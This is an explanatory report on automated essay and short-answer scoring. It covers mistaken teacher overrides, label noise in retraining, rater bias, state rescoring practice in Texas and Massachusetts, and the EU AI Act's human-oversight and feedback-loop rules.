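Teachers sometimes change a score that was right, and software that learns from overrides can't distinguish these changes from real corrections. As automated scoring improves, mistaken overrides will probably make up a growing share of all overrides, because teachers will have fewer wrong scores to fix and more right scores that they could change by mistake.

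### How a correction goes wrong

Ana's answer to the shirt problem, "I did 20 times 0.75", deserves 4 points out of 4. This table gives an invented example of each main cause of a bad correction:

| Cause | Example | What a system could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The teacher means to type 4 for Ana and types 1 | Ana's method is wrong |
| Misread rubric | She thinks students must calculate the discount first | One-step solutions are incomplete |
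| Personal severity | She never gives 4 points for an answer this short | Short answers are worth less |
| Allowance | She gives 4 points for a bare "0.75" because the student has been in hospital | A number alone is a full explanation |
| Anchored judgement | The software suggests 1 for Ana, and she raises it only to 3 | Ana's answer is worth 3 |
| Silence stored as approval | The software suggests 1 for Ana, and the teacher never opens the answer | The 1 was right |

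A teacher may be right to make an allowance for a student, but the corrected score is still a bad training example because nothing in the student's answer explains it.

Long grading sessions make errors more likely. *CHiLLER* notes that tiredness and the order in which a teacher reads the answers can lead to different grades for work of similar quality. ETS, the American testing organisation, also warns of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one feature of an essay affects how she judges the rest.

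Some recorded scores are hard to explain. Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023), in *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, give an example in which Chris has spent $9 of his $12 and his sister Jessie says, correctly, that he has spent exactly 0.75 of the money. One teacher gave the answer "Jessie is wrong" 0 points, while another gave "Jessie is incorrect" the full 4 points. The second teacher may have made a mistake or rewarded the student for handing something in, but the record doesn't show which.

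It is hard to tell from a count of overrides how many were improvements. In a course that used *PyEvalAI* (2025), a system for grading programming notebooks, the tutors' scores differed from the AI's on 95 of 277 solutions. The study did not measure how often two tutors would have differed from each other, so some of the 95 differences may reflect the tutors' taste or mistakes.

### When reviewing scores adds errors

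Suppose software scores 1,000 answers and gets 10% of them wrong. Teachers review every score, fix half of the wrong ones and spoil 2% of the right ones. The last column shows the same teachers reviewing better software, which gets only 2% wrong:

| | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong scores fixed | 50 | 10 |
| Right scores spoiled | 18 | about 20 |
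| All overrides | 68 | about 30 |
| Share of overrides that are mistaken | 26% | 66% |
| Wrong scores after review | 68 | about 30 |

With the weaker software, 18 of the 68 overrides are mistaken, but the review still reduces errors from 100 to 68. With the better software, about 20 of the 30 overrides are mistaken, and the review increases errors from 20 to about 30.

If the software gets a share *p* of scores wrong, and reviewers fix a share *c* of the wrong scores and spoil a share *s* of the right ones, the review reduces errors only if

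$$p\,c>(1-p)\,s$$

With the rates above, review reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 3.8% of scores wrong. At that threshold, half of the overrides are mistaken. A school could therefore check a sample of its overrides. If more than half are mistaken, the review is adding errors.

This calculation treats all errors as equal and leaves out overrides that replace one wrong score with another. A review that fixes 4-point errors and introduces 1-point ones could be worthwhile even if it raised the total number of errors. The rates would probably change too, because teachers who rarely see an error may check less carefully, and would then fix fewer wrong scores and spoil fewer correct ones.

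The error rate for essay scoring is far above 3.8%: the models from April 2026 put more than half of the psychology essays in the wrong degree class. The rate for short factual answers may be closer. Even for those answers, better software is a reason to review fewer scores rather than none, because the value of review depends on the error rate among the scores that teachers review. CHiLLER referred 29 answers at its usual threshold, and 19 of them had wrong grades. At the rates above, a teacher would fix nine or ten of the wrong grades and spoil almost none of the correct ones.

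The share of wrong training examples also depends on which records the software uses. If it trains only on overrides, 26% of its examples are wrong in the first case and 66% in the second, so more accurate scoring leaves it with worse training data. If it trains on every final score, including approved ones, only 6.8% and 3% are wrong. Including approvals makes mistaken overrides a smaller share of the data, but it also adds the scoring errors that teachers missed. The retraining tests of CHiL(L)Grader could not show either effect because the simulated teacher's corrections were perfect.

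### What 2,784 people did with AI suggestions

Beck and colleagues measured how often people fix wrong suggested values and spoil right ones, using company reports rather than student work. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, imitating errors that language models make on this task, and they knew the right values from an earlier study by experts. They scored participants on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

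Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, but this depended heavily on the kind of error:

| The suggested value | Share of participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Had a typing error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Came from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |
| Was right, but only specialist knowledge showed this | 21% |

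The last row covers a table from BlackBerry, where 79% of participants rejected a correct value. To recognise it as correct, they needed to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A system that learned from these judgements would probably get better at spotting typing errors and worse at the cases that need expertise. A majority vote would make the BlackBerry result worse. If three people each have a 79% chance of rejecting the value and judge independently, at least two will reject it 89% of the time.

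Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggested value as incorrect. They fixed fewer errors but also spoiled fewer correct values, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Beck and colleagues treat the lost corrections as a warning and suggest having one group flag errors and another fix them. The lesson for grading may be the opposite, because most scores from a good automated grader are right, while more than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong. Preventing mistaken overrides therefore matters more in grading, and requiring a little extra effort per override might improve the final scores.

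The same caution applies to the finding that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. They also rejected more correct values, which reduces accuracy only slightly when most suggestions are wrong. With a good automated grader, the sceptics might do worse than everyone else.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong didn't meaningfully affect how people judged the rest. But the task took only about nine minutes, which is too short to show what happens after hours of grading. The participants were online workers without special training, and teachers who know their subject should make fewer conceptual mistakes. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

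### Random errors and consistent ones

The harm that bad corrections do in training depends partly on how many there are, but also on whether they follow a pattern. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes the score that rater *j* gives answer *i* as

$$X_{ij}=T_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *T* is the true score and *ε* is the rater's error. A model that trains by minimising its squared error learns the average score that raters give to answers of a certain kind. If the errors average out to zero, that average is the true score, and with enough examples the slips do little harm. If the raters are all one point too harsh, the average is *T* − 1. The model then learns to be one point too harsh, and more examples from the same raters won't help.

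*The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets* (Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) used data from a large writing assessment to examine how two flaws in human scoring affect software trained on the scores. The flaws were *severity*, the tendency to give lower scores than other raters, and *centrality*, the tendency to stick to the middle of the scale. When the training scores contained these effects, the software could reproduce them. The study used an older kind of scoring software, but a language model trained on one harsh teacher's overrides would probably become harsher too.

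Tests outside grading also suggest that models tolerate random errors much better than errors with a pattern. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) tested BERT, an early language model, on sorting texts by topic. When the researchers replaced 70% of the training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. On texts in Hausa, a West African language, an automatic method had produced labels that were about half wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 35%. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points if 3.5% of labels are wrong at random, but by 1.3 points if the same number of errors are between options that are easy to confuse.

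Grading probably produces many errors of the more harmful kind, because teachers confuse neighbouring marks more often than distant ones and may misread a rubric the same way every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues more generally that human errors depend on the item, the person and the occasion, although much research on training data treats them as random.

Random errors do cause trouble when researchers measure how good the software is. Even a perfect grader would not fully agree with imperfect human scores. Uto shows that the highest QWK it could reach is about

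$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/J}}$$

Here *σ_T²* is the variance of the true scores, *σ_ε²* is the variance of each rater's errors, and *J* is the number of raters whose scores the researchers average. If the variances are 9 and 4, the limit is √(9/11) = 0.90 with two raters and √(9/13) = 0.83 with one. Uto checked the formula by simulating 1,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 10:

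| Typical rater error (standard deviation) | QWK of a perfect grader with the average of two raters | QWK between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 point | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 2 points | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 3 points | 0.80 | 0.48 |

When two raters make errors of 2 points, a perfect grader agrees with the average of their scores much better than they agree with each other. Software that exceeds the raters' level of agreement may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

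Wrong corrections are a problem for systems that treat every disagreement with a human as a software error. GradeHITL treats every score that differs from the expert's this way, though its tests used scores from more than one expert, which should have removed many human errors. If a school used one teacher's scores instead, the system would sometimes rewrite a good rubric to match her mistakes.

### Learning only from reviewed answers

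When a system refers only low-confidence answers to a teacher, as *CHiL(L)Grader* does, the errors it makes with high confidence go uncorrected. The answers the teacher reviews also give a misleading picture of the class.

Suppose the software refers 100 of 1,000 answers to the teacher, and she finds that 40 of those have wrong scores. She also grades a random 90 of the other 900 and finds three wrong scores. Each answer in the random sample stands for ten, so she can estimate that 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 of the 1,000 scores are wrong, or 7%. Counting all 190 graded answers equally would put the error rate at 23% (43 of 190). When the software retrains, it could also give each sampled answer ten times the weight. The school would have no estimate without the sample, but the estimate is rough because the sample contains only three errors, and the true total could easily be anywhere from about 50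 to 125.

The teacher may also make mistakes in the sample. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose having an expert recheck a random part of it. Their method uses the rechecked cases to estimate how the ordinary markers tend to go wrong, then adjusts the results for the whole sample. In tests on artificial data and on partly simulated data from Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The method improves estimates of totals and averages, such as the share of wrong scores in a year group, but doesn't identify which scores a teacher should change.

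### Judging software by scores it influenced

Final scores are an unreliable test of the software if teachers saw its suggestions before deciding on a score. In the first example with 1,000 scores, teachers changed 68, so the software matches the final score on the other 932. Its measured accuracy is 93.2%, although it got only 90% right. If the teachers had approved everything, its measured accuracy would have been 100%.

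The problem is worse when a school compares two systems. Suppose it replaces this software with a perfect grader and tests the new one on the same final scores. Because 68 of those final scores are wrong, the perfect grader also reaches 93.2%. The test would show no improvement, even though the old software made 100 errors and the new one makes none. If the teachers had fixed fewer than half of the old software's errors, the old software would have scored higher than the perfect grader.

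Having several people review each score doesn't solve this. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who saw the same suggestion may agree with each other because of it. They also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which people who corrected automatic suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked without them. Systematic errors do the most harm in training. If teachers defer more to harsh AI scores, as the Greek experiment suggests, software that retrains on their final scores could stay too harsh.

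### Checking corrections before using them

A second teacher can mark the answer without seeing the automated score or the first teacher's. Checking only the overrides takes fairly little work, since the first example has 68 of them. If the second teacher is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the first teacher's, she will contradict about 16 of the 18 mistaken overrides and about 5 of the 50 good ones. A third person then has to settle only about 21 cases. The 50 missed errors are among the approved scores, so she would also need to mark a sample of those answers to find any of them.

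Two markers often disagree even on short answers. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek, 2025) used biology answers from 2,861 students that experts had sorted into correct, incomplete and incorrect. The experts agreed on 80% of the answers, and a majority vote settled the rest. As the BlackBerry table shows, a majority vote gives the wrong result when most markers share the same misunderstanding.

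Recording a reason with each override would catch some problems that a second marker can't. If the teacher selects "illness", the software can change the grade but leave the answer out of its training data. It can also keep the student's mastery estimate unchanged, so that a tutoring system doesn't move the student on too soon. *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (Amorim et al., 2018) used raters' written comments to look for signs of bias, and proposed leaving essays with suspect scores out of training. A short list of reasons would probably be better than a required comment, because too much extra work could discourage teachers from fixing real errors.

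The software also needs a separate label for scores that no teacher has responded to. If it stores "approved" only when a teacher has opened the answer and confirmed the score, it can leave unreviewed scores out of its training data. This won't help when a teacher clicks "approve" without reading the answer.

### Keeping one teacher's standards out of other classes

A school can also limit how far a correction spreads by giving each teacher her own settings on top of a shared model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with mathematics answers, apparently from ASSISTments. Their model calculates the probability that teacher *j* gives score *c* as

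$$P(c)\propto e^{\alpha_j(z_c+b_{c,j})}$$

Here *z_c* is the shared model's estimate of how well score *c* fits the answer, *b_{c,j}* is how much teacher *j* favours or avoids that score, and *α_j* is how consistent she is. Suppose the shared model finds 3 and 4 points equally likely for an answer. For a teacher with an *α* of 1 and a *b* of −1 for 4 points, the chance of a 4 rather than a 3 falls from 50% to 27%.

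Kappa was 0.617 for a model that ignored who was scoring, 0.628 with personal settings, and 0.641 when those settings could also vary with the question and answer. This small gain shows only that the model got better at predicting the score each teacher would give. If a teacher is too harsh, her personal model predicts her scores better by being too harsh as well. This keeps her harshness from affecting other classes, but it doesn't help her own students.

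Most teachers had also scored too few answers for personal settings. Zhang and colleagues had data from 891 teachers but kept only the 203 who had scored enough answers. Among the few answers that more than one teacher had scored, kappa between the teachers was 0.083. Those answers were probably unusual, because a model that didn't account for who was scoring could hardly have reached 0.617 if teachers generally agreed so little.

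For an exam that many classes take, it would be fairer to measure how harshly each teacher grades and adjust the scores for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, made this kind of adjustment to 15 people's ratings of news summaries, most of them written by AI. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook the model with the highest raw ratings. This shows that differences between raters can decide which system looks best, though it doesn't prove that the new ranking is right.

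This kind of adjustment works only if several people rate some of the same work. If only Ana's teacher marks Ana's class, low scores could mean that the teacher is harsh or that the class is weak, and no one can calculate which from the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item, with overlap between raters, which is much more marking than most schools do.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

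Some training methods try to detect wrong labels or give them less weight. In the 2022 BERT tests, the best of these beat ordinary training by less than 4% with random errors and less than 1.5% with realistic ones, and some did worse than ordinary training. In work closer to grading, *Zero-Shot Grammar Competency Estimation Using Large Language Model Generated Pseudo Labels* (2025) trained a model to score grammar using imperfect scores from a language model. The model's accuracy and stability depended strongly on the ratio of clean to noisy examples, which is a reason to collect some reliable scores instead of counting on the training method alone.

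Software can also pick out suspicious labels for a person to check. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested this on photographs of plants and animals after giving 40% of them a wrong label. The method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 99.1% of the time when the wrong labels were random, and 85.2% of the time when they were related species. A mark that is one point off is more like a related-species error than a random one, so bad corrections in grading would probably be harder to find.

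A second marker should review suspicious corrections before anyone deletes them. If the software gives Ana's answer 1 point with high confidence, her teacher's 4 looks like a wrong label, and automatic deletion would remove the correction most useful for training the software. Disagreements can be valuable training data. In *Learning from Scoring Disagreements*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra training on answers that two versions of a grader had scored differently, which raised QWK by up to 3.9% on one dataset.

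### Testing and undoing an update

When a school tests a retrained model against the old one on a fixed set of answers, teachers need to grade that set without seeing any automated scores. Otherwise, the old model gets the advantage described above. The set should also include answers that are easy for both models to score, because an update can cause errors on answers that used to be scored correctly.

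The scores used to test an automated grader also have to be accurate. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items checked in two collections of logic problems. Correcting the errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. A school that tests graders against incorrect scores could reject a better grader or accept a worse one.

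A small test set is enough to catch a large failure, such as the collapse of CHiL(L)Grader's Llama model, but not a small change. If the new model fixes 14 errors in a set of 200 answers and introduces 8, the net gain of six could easily be chance. The school should also repeat the test when a supplier updates its model, since scores can change even without new corrections. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, calls this "version instability" in its subtitle.

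If a bad update gets through, the school can go back to the old version. This fixes future scores but not the ones students have already received. The software needs to record which version produced each score so that someone can regrade the affected work. Teachers may also have made corrections while looking at the bad version's scores, and those corrections need checking before they go into the next round of training.

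A bad rule in the prompt can quickly do a lot of damage, but it is easier to undo. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, added a short "strict grader" instruction to the prompts of 17 open models grading computer science exams. For 14 of the models, the average error rose to 8 points or more, or the model stopped grading. The researchers traced the damage to two sentences. One of them, "never give partial credit", alone made two of the three models they examined stop grading. Deleting the sentence should restore the old behaviour for later answers.

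Habibullah and colleagues also fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 graded answers, and the harsh instructions then had almost no effect on them. This protects students from a careless rule, but it might also block a teacher's legitimate request for stricter grading.

Corrections that a teacher types into a running chat are harder to keep track of. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok and GPT models grade 180 submissions from a software engineering course. As the conversation history grew, the models' grading drifted away from the human experts' scores. A teacher grading with a chatbot can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each student and pasting in the same checked rubric.

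## Rescoring and oversight rules in official testing: Texas, Massachusetts and the EU

Scoring software has less opportunity to learn from corrections on a state test than in a classroom. Hundreds of thousands of students answer the same questions within a couple of weeks, and software that changed its standard halfway through would score them inconsistently. A successful challenge may therefore change one student's score without affecting how the software scores anyone else. Texas seems to handle challenges this way. In Massachusetts, a teacher's complaint in 2025 led to new scores for about 1,400 essays.

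### How the Texas engine learns its standard

Texas tests students from third grade through high school with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has scored the written answers first, except on the Spanish version, which only people score. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine trains on human-scored answers from earlier trials of each question. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the agency trained it on 3,000 answers that had been through two rounds of human scoring.

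The engine isn't a chatbot. It measures features of the writing, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, along with features related to meaning, and each question has its own models. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, describes how it scores an essay. Two human raters would normally mark the essay for ideas and for language conventions, and the student's score on each is the sum of their marks. The engine imitates this with two models, one trained on first raters' marks and the other on second raters' marks. The probability of a total score *s* is

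$$P(s)=\sum_k P_1(k)\,P_2(s-k)$$

where *P₁(k)* is the first model's probability for a mark of *k*, and *P₂* is the second model's. Suppose the first model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for 0, 1 and 2 marks, and the second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The probability of a total of 2 is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. A total of 3 has a probability of 0.33, so the student gets 2 out of 4 by a narrow margin.

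In spring 2024, Texas's contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained every scoring model a few days after testing closed, using about 232,000 answers from the live tests that people had scored. The new models then rescored everyone's answers before anyone received a result. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the program does not "learn" from one response to the next. That is accurate, but the program did learn from that year's students in this single round of retraining.

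This design avoids several of the problems with learning from corrections. The human raters don't see the engine's score, so it can't anchor them. The training answers also come from a random sample rather than from the answers that were difficult for the engine. But the sample covered only the first students whose human scores were ready, and it consisted mostly of answers on which two raters had agreed. The models were therefore trained on relatively few borderline answers. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium had only 2,515 answers for retraining and testing combined.

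Neither of the agency's documents lists answers rescored on request as training data. Those answers would be of limited use anyway, because Texas usually publishes questions after using them and uses new scoring models for the next year's questions.

### Which answers a person sees

The technical report covers 9.7 million answers from spring 2024. This table shows how they got their final scores, with the first and last rows calculated from the published percentages:

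| How the answer got its final score | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| A software rule gave it zero, and nobody looked at it | 2% | 10% |
| A human scored it as part of a random sample | 10% | 9% |
| An expert scored it because the engine found it unusual | 2% | 4% |
| A human scored it because the engine had low confidence | 16% | 16% |
| The engine's own score stood | 70% | 61% |

The rules in the first row give zero to answers that are blank, refuse the task, repeat the same text, or are mostly in Spanish. Essays also get zero if they have eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the instructions. Most of these zeros are probably right, but the size of the random sample suggests that Cambium drew it only from the remaining answers, so the routine check would not reveal a bad rule. In third grade, the rules gave zero to about 16% of essays,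 the highest share of any grade.

The confidence check has a different weakness. Each model refers the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence to people, however accurate the model is overall, so a worse engine would refer about the same number. (The total is above 10% because the original and retrained models each referred some.)

On short answers in the random sample, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 84.8% of the time. On essays, it matched the human score for ideas, which runs from 0 to 6, only 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the grade. It was off by two points or more on 7% to 13% of essays. These figures may slightly overstate the engine's accuracy, because it was retrained on part of the sample.

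Texas also requires the engine's average score to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. Every question passed in 2024, but the limit is fairly loose. The standard deviation for ideas scores is about 2, so an engine that scored students 0.3 points too low on average would still pass. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough.

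### What happens when a district asks for a rescore

Parents can raise concerns about a score, but district staff have to file the request for a rescore. A person then scores the answer again. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that a rescore can't lower the score and that the district pays $50 if the score doesn't go up.

Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca. The 2024 figure may be incomplete or count something different, since Dallas alone reported submitting more than 4,600 answers that year. About 28% of the 2025 requests had led to a change by July 2025. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21% of the number of requests.

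These percentages don't show how often the engine is wrong, because districts choose which tests to submit and have a financial reason to pick tests whose scores are likely to rise. Rescoring also can't lower a score, so only disagreements in the student's favour change the result. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave different scores for ideas on about 46% of essays, though their averages were nearly equal. Roughly half of those differences would have favoured the student, so if people had rescored essays picked at random, about 23% would have gained points for ideas. For short answers, the same calculation gives only about 6%. The overall success rates are therefore not far from what ordinary disagreement between scorers would produce.

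Third grade is harder to explain this way. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across the state submitted for rescoring received higher scores. In Dallas the figure was 85%, and nearly 40% of the tests gained at least 4 points out of 10. The automatic zeros are one possible cause, because an essay that wrongly gets zero can gain many points when a person reads it. The state could test this guess by having people score a random sample of third-grade essays, including those that got zero under a software rule.

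Menchaca's article also reports that computers had given 58% of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. In 2024 people gave 28% of all final scores. If that share was similar in 2026, people gave a larger share of the raised scores than of scores overall. People score the harder answers, though, so this doesn't show that they are less accurate. To allow a comparison, the state would need to publish how many computer scores and how many human scores districts submitted for rescoring.

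In July 2025, Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals rejected a group of school districts' challenge to automated scoring in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The court noted that the districts had offered no expert evidence against the engine, while several experts had testified for it. It also dismissed the rescoring results, reasoning that they show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. This is a fair point about any single essay, but Texas treats the human score as final whenever the two differ, so under the state's own rule a higher score on review corrects the engine's.

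### Who gets a correction, and when

The fee makes access to corrections unequal. A Dallas high school principal told The Dallas Morning News that parents at his school, where most students come from low-income families, would be unlikely to risk $50. The district took on that risk and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Twenty-two received higher scores, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed a free human rescore for any student who failed a test with machine-scored written answers.

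Rescores can also arrive too late to count in a school's published rating. In 2025, about a quarter of the grade 3 to 8 tests that the Arlington district submitted for rescoring came back with higher scores. District officials told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that five schools still received lower A–F ratings than they deserved when the state published them. After an appeal, six schools gained a letter grade and 38 others improved by less than a letter grade, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

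A review that doesn't depend on requests can reach more students. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported on an annual check of answers that were a number, a word or a short phrase, which the scoring engine doesn't handle. About 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams gained points, or roughly 27,000 exams. That was about twice as many as improved through rescoring requests that year, and districts didn't have to choose which exams to review or risk a fee.

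### The Massachusetts essay error

The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) also uses AI to score essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays received wrong scores in 2025 because of what the state called a temporary technical issue. The state said this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which is inconsistent with the total, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average almost ten per district.

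A Lowell teacher, who taught third grade according to the education company newsletter ClassCloud, noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. A district administrator reread three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by one or two points, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others. It had resolved the problem by early August.

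Human checking had not caught the error first. Kang, a critic, writes in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* that people look at 10% of the work. If that is right and the check was random, people should have seen about 140 of the 1,400 essays. It is unclear why this raised no alarm, but the way testing agencies usually monitor an engine may explain it. The 140 essays would have been about one in 540 of those checked. Even if every affected essay had lost six points, the statewide average score would have fallen by only about 0.01.

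Checks on averages and overall agreement can show that an engine is generally too harsh, but they can easily miss a rare fault that seriously harms a few students. Investigating every essay in the sample where the person's and the engine's scores differ by several points would be a better check for such faults. If the engine gives a 0 to even one essay that a person gives a 6, that is enough reason to look for similar cases.

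The Lowell correction helped far more students than a Texas rescore does because Cognia treated it as evidence of a wider fault, which didn't require the software to learn from the correction.

### What EU law requires of a grading system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, Annex III lists systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, including outcomes used to steer a student's learning. This covers both an exam grader and a tutoring system that uses its estimate of a student's mastery to choose the next problem. The list also includes systems that decide on admissions or detect cheating in tests.

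Article 6 exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from her usual pattern. Software that suggests a mark before the teacher decides would have a weaker case for exemption. Systems that profile people aren't exempt, and these might include tutoring systems that record each student's abilities. According to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

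These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems such as exam graders from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires companies to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Under Article 26, a school or exam board that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

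The Act doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch, what share of scores she must check or how long she must spend on each answer. A school could appoint a qualified teacher, tell her about automation bias and give her an override button, and she might still approve most of the wrong scores, as the experiment with Greek teachers suggests.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require a person to review every score. Oversight has to suit the risks and the setting, so a system like the one in Texas, where people see fewer than a third of the answers, might be acceptable. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made entirely by software when they significantly affect a person, and it could require more human involvement. Article 14 also doesn't require reviewers to score some answers without seeing the automated score, although the Texas system already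 works that way.

### Feedback loops under Article 15

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers of systems that keep learning after they go into use must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

This would apply most clearly to an automated grader that retrains on scores its reviewers approved, including its own mistakes that they didn't correct. Training only on answers that people marked without seeing the automated score would reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't say which measures are enough or how a school would show that they had worked.

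It is also unclear how much a system has to change before it counts as learning. Retraining the model's weights after each batch surely qualifies. Adding to a store of graded examples, like the one at ASSISTments, is a less clear case. The rule's aim suggests that it should cover this too, but a developer could argue that adding an example is ordinary data entry.

The developer of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must normally repeat the assessment after a substantial change. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment, so a yearly retraining planned this way could go ahead without a new assessment. Developers of educational scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body necessarily checks the retraining plan.

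### A locked engine or one that updates

Suppose 1,000 students take a test on Monday and another 1,000 take it on Friday. In each group, 50 use a correct method that the engine doesn't recognise, and each of them loses a point. The engine could handle this in three ways:

| What the engine does | Monday's students who lose a point | Friday's students who lose a point |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 | 50 |
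| Learns the method on Wednesday | 50 | 0 |
| Learns the method after Friday and rescores everyone | 0 | 0 |

The locked engine makes the most errors, but it always gives the same answer the same mark. The engine that updates on Wednesday halves the errors, but a student who takes the test on Monday can lose a point for an answer that earns full marks on Friday. If the test ranks students for a limited number of places, some of those who took it on Monday could miss out on a place because of that difference. The inconsistency would matter much less for weekly homework, where waiting until the end of term to fix the error would be worse.

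The third option is close to what Texas did in 2024, and it seems the best choice for a major exam. It works only if students can wait for their results, because a state would struggle to lower scores after releasing them. A bad update would affect everyone, so the state has to test the new models on human-scored answers before using them. This option still doesn't treat all students identically. In Texas, answers that the original models sent to people kept their human scores, while similar answers could get their final scores from the retrained engine.

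In its 2024 technical report, the agency considers getting human scores back sooner so that it can retrain the engine earlier in the testing period. This would speed up the results, but the models would depend even more on the first students to take the test. If schools that test early differ from those that test late, the engine might be less accurate for the late schools. A random sample from the whole testing period would avoid this, but the results would take longer.

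Locking an engine doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The fault in Massachusetts was temporary, so two equally good essays could presumably have received very different scores if the engine processed only one of them during the fault.

Retraining on each year's human scores also carries over any change in how strictly people mark. If the Texas raters became harsher one year, the engine would too, and the two would still agree, so comparing their scores would not reveal the change. To detect it, the state could mix essays from earlier years into the raters' work and compare the new marks with the old ones. England's exam boards do something similar with answers that senior examiners have already marked.
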